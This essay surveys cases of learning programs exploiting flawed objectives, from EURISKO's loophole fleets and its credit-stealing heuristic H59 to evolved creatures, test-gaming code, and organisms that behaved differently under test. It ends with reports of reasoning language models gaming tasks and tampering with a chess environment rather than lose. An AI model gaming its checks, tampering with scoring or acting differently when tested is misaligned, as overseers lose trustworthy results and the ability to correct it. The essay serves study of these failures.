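The fleet also had a way to avoid losing. In one simulated battle, a tiny, agile ship survived round after round because the enemy could not hit it, so EURISKO began to include one in its designs. Under the 1981 rules, a losing player could leave this ship alone in the front line, withdraw the others for repairs, and then in effect start the battle again. Lenat, who called such ships "stalemate guarantors", explained this to his opponent in the final, who had nothing that could hit the small ship and resigned. The fleet could force a stalemate and still keep its means of winning, unlike the copies in the story of the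 emptied board.

The organisers then prohibited repairs during battle, among other changes, and EURISKO designed a new fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships and won the 1982 tournament too. In a companion paper, Lenat mentions a loophole in the new rules that involved a damaged ship sinking itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

Later accounts gave that detail more weight. Gladwell (2009), in *How David Beats Goliath*, quotes Lenat's recollection that any damaged ship would sink itself, and presents this as EURISKO's answer to the new rules. In his 1983 papers, Lenat treats the self-sinking as one loophole among several. He credits the win in the final to ships with strong weapons and practically no defence, whose presence led the opponent to resign.

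Lenat wanted EURISKO to win the tournament, so he did not mind that it had found loopholes instead of principles of naval warfare. The game's publishers had not intended such fleets, but the fleets did what Lenat wanted. In contrast, the bicycle that rode in circles failed to do what its designers wanted, which was to reach the goal.

### How far Lenat steered the program

Lenat checked EURISKO's results after about every 12 hours of machine time. He removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He attributed about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and wrote that neither could have won alone.

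Lenat writes that the program produced all the innovative designs, but that he had to recognise the importance of some of them. One example was a fighter that could travel to the battle without a carrier. By his account, EURISKO found this tactic more or less by accident and did not identify it as significant.

Lenat's paper describes no run without his intervention, so his 60/40 split is an impression, not a measurement. A contributor to the forum thread *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* argues that Lenat probably won the tournament himself, using EURISKO for tedious simulations. The 1983 paper gives this view some support, because it reports that the runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet. If that player designed it by hand, then a person could find the main idea without EURISKO.

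Lenat, however, was not an expert player who could have supplied the tricks himself. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) quotes him as saying that he had never played the game before the tournament. The best reading is that Lenat filtered the results of EURISKO's search, and nobody knows how well the search would have done without his filtering.

It is also uncertain whether the 1981 win made EURISKO the top-ranked player in the United States, as Lenat wrote. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's blog post, lists two other national competitions that year, each with a different winner, and says there was no play-off between them. According to Johnson, the organisers told Lenat after the second win that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, and he stopped competing.

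### The heuristic that claimed credit

EURISKO rated its heuristics from 0 to 1000 by how useful they had been. It also recorded which heuristic had produced each discovery. The rating of H59, one of the first heuristics it created, quickly rose to 999.

Lenat examined H59 and at first could not see what was so valuable about it. When he monitored it as it ran, he saw that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, so it received credit for other heuristics' work.

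This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the heuristics could not modify it. Samuel's checkers program never had this problem with its piece count because its learning procedure could not alter that count.

Lenat describes another fault that corrected itself. EURISKO created a heuristic for treating all machine-made heuristics as bad and deleting them. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first EURISKO deleted.

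### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. The program chose which creatures reproduced using a fitness function that measured each one's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped the creatures would walk or crawl.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further. Height helped because a taller body moves further when it falls. In a rough calculation, if a stiff pole 10 metres tall topples without sliding, its midpoint moves 5 metres sideways, an average of half a metre per second over ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much, though neither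 can walk. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its movement.

Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jumped. He first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that scored well by standing still.

Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, which removed the advantage of a static tower. Some new creatures appeared to jump nearly ten times as high as before. When he watched them, he saw long poles with heavy heads. Each pole kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, swinging the foot high into the air. Tall creatures could therefore still score well by falling over.

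These creatures obeyed the simulated laws of physics. A perfect simulator would have given them the same scores, so only a change to the measurement could help.

### Creatures and machines that used errors in the physics

Sims's simulator for swimming creatures first used the Euler method, which moves each body part at its current speed for a short time step and then recalculates the forces. The method is accurate enough for slow motion, but its errors grow with speed. Some creatures exploited these errors by twitching small body parts rapidly, which moved them through the water at impossible speeds.

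A weight on a spring shows how such an error can create energy. Let x be its position, v its velocity and −ω²x its acceleration, where a larger ω means faster swings. Its energy is proportional to

E = v² + ω²x².

A time step of length Δt changes x to x + vΔt and v to v − ω²xΔt. Substituting these into the formula gives

new E = (1 + ω²Δt²) × old E.

A real weight on a frictionless spring would keep the same energy. In the simulation, if ωΔt is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1% over 100 steps. If the weight swings ten times as fast, ωΔt is 0.1 and the energy nearly triples in as many steps. Selection for speed therefore favors fast twitching, though nobody intended to reward it.

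Sims's jumping creatures exploited a fault in the collision code that let them launch themselves into the air by knocking the corners of two body parts together in a certain way. After he fixed faults like this, evolution produced other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have few cells, and during a long step the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The researchers had to raise the minimum size, adjust the time steps and increase the damping on ground contact.

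In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control programs for a system that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected slow progress, but the programs got nearly perfect scores almost at once, even with heavy bombers. Feldt found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. Some programs applied a force so large that the computer could not store the number, and the stored value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

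Fixing one error in a model may expose another. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model allowed. After they corrected the model, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### Passing a test without doing the task

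GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code and scores each version by how many tests it passes. In one evaluation, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

Another experiment compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a file. Many programs suddenly received perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the test gave full marks when the files were missing. The deletion raised its rivals' scores as well as its own, which shows that a sudden improvement across a whole population can have one cause.

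Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying computer programs from copying faster. After each mutation, he measured the new program's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the program if it was faster than its parent. The rates stayed level for a while and then rose, because the programs had evolved to pass the test.

Ofria found that his test environment always supplied the same inputs. The surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test but copied quickly elsewhere. He made the inputs vary as they did in the main environment. Performing certain tasks sped up copying, and some organisms then performed those tasks only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main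 environment.

This case is awkward for anyone who tests a game-learning program on a fixed set of positions, because the test becomes part of the training if its results decide which versions are kept.

### The noughts-and-crosses player that crashed its rivals

In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. Most of the programs used conventional search, but one used an evolved neural network that chose the coordinates of its next move through units with an exponential output.

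With an exponential output, a small change in the network can produce a huge change in the move. Raising the input from 5 to 14 raises the output from about 148 to about 1.2 million. The evolved player began to open with moves extremely far from the rest of the board. Its rivals enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. A grid of one million by one million squares would need about a terabyte even at one byte per square.

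Placing a piece far away is legal on an infinite board, so the player won under the contest's rules without learning to make five in a row. The flaw was in how its opponents stored the board. A program that stored only a list of occupied squares would have kept running, and could probably have won because the distant piece was of no use to its opponent.

Risto Miikkulainen, who taught the class, co-wrote the paper, so this is a participant's account published 21 years later. Lehman and colleagues do not say how many games the player won this way.

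### Misleading patterns in the training examples

Programs can also exploit an accidental pattern in the examples they learn from. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were safe to eat. The researchers changed which objects were safe in each generation so that the networks could not inherit the answer, but the best networks still ignored most of their inputs.

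The researchers had presented safe and poisonous objects alternately, so a network could succeed by refusing an object after a safe one and accepting an object after a poisonous one. This shortcut stopped working once the researchers randomised the order.

Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, has told a similar story about a chess program from Donald Michie's group. The program learned from grandmaster games and then gave away its queen for little. Grandmasters who sacrifice a queen usually win, so the program supposedly learned that losing the queen led to winning.

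The explanation makes statistical sense because the record contains the sacrifices grandmasters chose but not the positions where they considered one and rejected it. Suppose a player could give up the queen in 100,000 positions, and doing so wins in only 100. If grandmasters find those 100 and wrongly sacrifice in ten others, the recorded sacrifices win 100 times out of 110, or 91% of the time. A program that sacrificed its queen in all 100,000 positions would win 0.1% of the time.

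But Kasparov's account is second-hand, and confirming that the program existed and behaved this way would require a report or recollection from someone in Michie's group. Thrun reported first-hand that NeuroChess learned its early queen moves from grandmaster games, which is better evidence for the same mechanism.

### How reliable the stories are

Here, a primary report is an account that the person who ran the program wrote within a few years of running it. A later recollection is a participant's account from after that period.

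| Case | Source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO's fleets and H59 | Lenat | Primary report |
| Self-sinking ships as the answer to the 1982 rules | Gladwell, quoting Lenat | Later recollection, stronger than the primary report |
| Sims's falling, twitching and jumping creatures | Lehman and colleagues, with Sims as a co-author | Later recollection |
| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Lehman and colleagues, with Feldt as a co-author | Later recollection |
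| The noughts-and-crosses crash | Lehman and colleagues, with Miikkulainen as a co-author | Later recollection |
| The queen sacrifice | Kasparov | Untraced retelling |

Primary reports can be wrong about causes, as Lenat may be about his share of the credit. Researchers' later recollections can also be accurate, especially when they explain how the researcher found and fixed the fault. Lehman and colleagues describe their collection as fact-checked, and several of its stories concern experiments the researchers had already published.

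Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes, received 90 submissions and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Even if every story is accurate, the collection can't show how often such things happen, because they did not count the runs in which nothing odd occurred. A hundred stories of exploits could come from 1,000 runs or from 100,000.

The bias also works in the other direction, because researchers often fix bugs without mentioning them and can't report exploits that nobody notices. Lehman and colleagues write that a mismatch between the intended and the actual objective is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners. They are comparing this with other kinds of surprise, not estimating the share of ordinary runs that go wrong.

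### Comparison with current models

Recent studies run many trials on a fixed set of tasks, so they can measure how often language models exploit flaws in those tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports such behaviour in models from all the leading AI companies. Training models to reason with reinforcement learning substantially increased the behaviour, as did letting them reason for longer. Standard countermeasures applied during use reduced it but did not eliminate it. In most of the test environments, at least one model rarely exploited the flaw, so the tasks did not force models to do so.

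In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, had language models play chess against the Stockfish engine. According to a summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 tampered with the chess environment in a substantial fraction of trials rather than lose. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried this only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

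Like H59, the language models could alter the system that kept the score. Sims's creatures came to fall over through generations of selection on one measure of speed, whereas the language models began tampering during a game, though the models' earlier training may have rewarded similar shortcuts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* could not settle this because, without access to the companies' training environments, it could not separate exploits learned there from a general effect of training models to reason.
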